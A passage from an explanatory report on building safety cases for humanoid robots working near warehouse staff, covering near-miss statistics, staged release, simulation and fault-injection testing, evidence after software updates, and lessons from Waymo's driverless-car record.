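| The robot sits down in time without falling | hundreds of trials with loads, pushes and faults | a promotional video, with no success rate |
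| The robot rarely falls in normal work | a count of falls over thousands of hours | no published rate |
| A fall onto a worker would not injure them seriously | tests with a dummy | simple physics points the other way |
| Workers are trained, and blind corners have sensors | site inspection, training records | an employer can show this today |
| Serious injuries happen less than once in a million hours | about 3 million hours among people without one | not supported |

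The safety argument depends on keeping people out of range of a standing robot, because a fall could injure someone badly. The claims that the robot will detect people and sit down therefore matter most, but little public evidence supports them. A company can justify using the robots behind barriers on this evidence, but not yet in the shared aisle.

**Staged release** lets a company collect the missing evidence with less risk. The robots can first work behind barriers with the detector switched on, while separate cameras record everyone who walks past. The recordings show which people the detector missed, and the barriers protect those people from injury. If the results are good enough, the company can open the aisle to a few trained workers, with an attendant present.

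The company can judge this stage by counting *near misses*, because waiting for injuries would be dangerous and slow. A near miss here means a worker coming within falling range of a robot that is still standing. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 leads to a serious injury. The target of one injury in a million hours then corresponds to one near miss in 1,000 hours. In 60 days the five robots work 6,000 hours, so at that rate they would have six near misses on average.

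With no more than one near miss, the 95% upper bound is below the limit and the company can move to the next stage. If the true rate were at the limit, twelve or more near misses would happen only about 2% of the time, so with that many the rate is almost certainly too high and the robots should go back behind barriers. With two to eleven, the attendant stays and engineers look for the causes. The weak point is the assumed ratio of one in 1,000, which nobody has measured for humanoids.

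Incident reports have to cover falls, contacts and near misses as well as injuries, together with the software version and the hours spent near people, which are needed to calculate a rate. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring such indicators continuously on collaborative robot arms, so that a company can reassess and update the safety case during use, but notes that practical applications are still scarce. Workers should also be able to report near misses directly to whoever reviews the safety case, because a supervisor who needs the robots running has a reason not to pass them on.

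The company should write down its **conditions for withdrawal** before the first robot enters the aisle. Besides the near-miss limit, they could include any serious injury, any unexplained fall near a person, and any case where the building's sensors detected a worker close to a robot but the robot did not. If any condition is met, the company takes every robot with the same software out of the aisle until someone has found the cause. If it set these rules only after an accident, it would be deciding under pressure from late orders.

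### Simulation, deliberate faults and stress tests

A simulator can run millions of encounters without endangering anyone, but only a comparison with real trials can show whether its results are right. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *PolaRiS* for policies that control a robot arm. They turned short videos of six real scenes into simulations, then ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. In the worst scene it was 0.81. An older simulated benchmark was much less informative, because nearly all the policies scored 90–95% on it despite large differences on the real robot.

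Before testing, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations, because without this step the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. This is reasonable for a research comparison, but in a safety case it means that the tested network differs slightly from the one on the robot.

Generated video can also serve as a simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores across eight policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. A developer can accept that error when choosing between policies, but a safety case depends on the actual success rate, and overestimating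 it would be dangerous. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports that correlation can be unstable when policies have similar real success rates, as an update and the previous version are likely to.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues correct for simulator errors by pairing some simulated trials with real ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers repeat 40 of those trials on the real robot, which succeeds 30 times, while the simulated one succeeded 36 times. The real success rate in those 40 trials is 15 points lower than the simulated rate, so they lower the overall estimate from 90% to 75%. In the researchers' experiments, this method needed 20–25% fewer real trials for the same precision.

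That saving is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare injuries. If an injury happens once in a million hours, 40 paired trials will almost certainly contain none, so engineers can't use them to tell whether the simulator predicts the injury rate correctly.

A safety score can also leave out a hazard. In *FAITH* (2026), a simulated G1 has to keep out of protected regions, and a fall doesn't count as unsafe. When the robot was pushed, the method with the highest safety score gave up some balance to keep its distance. That might be more dangerous for a person standing just outside the robot's path, who could be hit if it fell.

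Simulation is better at finding hazards than at measuring how often they occur. Google DeepMind's researchers edited images to put dangerous objects into a scene, let the policy act in the generated video, and looked for unsafe movements. They then reproduced some of those movements with real props. One reproduced failure shows that a hazard exists, even if the simulator predicts rates poorly.

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose, for example by delaying a message, blinding a camera or weakening a leg motor. It can save a lot of testing time. If the robot sits down safely in all 300 of 300 trials, its chance of failing is at most 1% per fault by the rule of three. If these faults occur once in 10,000 working hours, they cause an uncontrolled fall at most about once in a million hours. At ten minutes per trial, the tests take 50 hours. The result covers only the kinds of fault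 that engineers thought of, and depends on how well they know the fault rate.

*Stress tests* put the robot in difficult surroundings. For example, a dummy can slide out from behind a stack of bins in poor light while the robot turns on a wet floor. Engineers choose these conditions because they are hard, so the failure rate in these tests isn't the rate to expect in normal work. The company can use the results to find the robot's limits and set the permitted lighting, floor conditions and speed.

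### What evidence survives an update

Intertek, a certification company, warns that a robot's original validation can become invalid if the robot learns after deployment. An ordinary software update can have the same effect. For example, after Amazon's engineers retrained their balance controller to avoid extreme joint targets, it completed fewer motions.

Testing every new version from scratch would be most convincing, but it takes too long. If 500 robots get a new policy every month, each version collects about 300,000 hours, enough to bound the rate of serious injuries at one per 100,000 hours, before the count restarts. Combining the hours from all versions gives a longer record, but it applies to the new policy only if that policy is no more dangerous than the old ones, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

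A *regression suite* is a fixed set of tests that engineers repeat after each change. It is good at catching an update that breaks something the old version could do, but it can't show that a failure is rare enough. If a detector finds the person in all 3,000 staged encounters, it may still miss one in 1,000. At 20 encounters an hour, that is one missed person every 50 hours. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may also fit it to the tests, so an assessor should keep some test scenes secret.

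The third approach is to base as many safety claims as possible on the separate safety controller. The controller enforces a speed limit whatever the policy commands, so evidence for the limit remains valid when the policy changes. Other claims depend on the policy indirectly. A new version might make the robot carry bins higher and block a camera, or start sitting down from an untested posture. If the robot takes busier routes and meets 60 people an hour instead of 20, the same detector will miss three times as many people an hour.

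Engineers can turn such assumptions into limits on bin height, posture and routes, which the safety controller checks. A new policy that stays within these limits would need to pass the regression suite and go through a short staged release. A new person detector or whole-body controller would need much more evidence, because the claims about detection and sitting down depend on those parts. This approach seems the most practical of the three, although it helps a humanoid less than a wheeled robot, which doesn't need a learned balance controller to stop safely.

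### What self-driving cars can teach

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the kind of safety record that humanoid makers lack. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about three serious-injury crashes, or 0.01 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 0.21 per million miles, which would be 58 crashes over the same distance. The 95% upper bound for three crashes is 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, the cars drove for 13.6 million hours, about 200 times as long as Agility's robots have worked.

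The early record couldn't have shown this, because even after one million miles without a serious injury, the upper bound would have been 3 per million miles, 14 times the human rate. At that distance, Waymo (2023) also relied on reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoided collisions. It still describes its mileage data as "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Humanoid makers will also have to use a safety case, because they must decide whether a robot can share an aisle with people long before they have millions of hours of operating data.

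Waymo's comparison also depends on records that others keep. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury, and police reports provide a crash rate for human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate for all injury crashes because about 32% of them never reach the police. The equivalent human rate for judging a humanoid would be how often people who carry bins seriously injure a colleague per hour of that work.

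The comparison with cars has limits. Melonie Wise told Tech Briefs that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are meant to touch things. Unlike a stationary car, a humanoid can also fall over when it loses power. Waymo's cars do one job on public roads, so experience in one city is at least partly relevant to the next. A humanoid that switches from handling bins to handling glass bottles has a new set of hazards, and its earlier operating hours may provide little evidence about them.

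Some of the companies that recommend comparing humanoid robots with self-driving cars would profit if robot makers took their advice. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data-annotation company, who wants makers to feed every failure back into training. The article puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. UL, which sells certification, wants to apply lessons from cars to robots, and NVIDIA has extended its car-safety system to humanoids.

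As Koetsier's article points out, a polished demonstration shows nothing about rare situations. But each time developers collect failures and retrain on them, they produce a new policy, which weakens the evidence from the previous one. Waymo's 271 million miles must also span many software versions, but they are persuasive because the injury rate is low across all of them and outsiders can check the crashes against public reports. Robot makers could let outsiders check their records too, without buying anything, by publishing injuries, falls and hours near people for every version they release.
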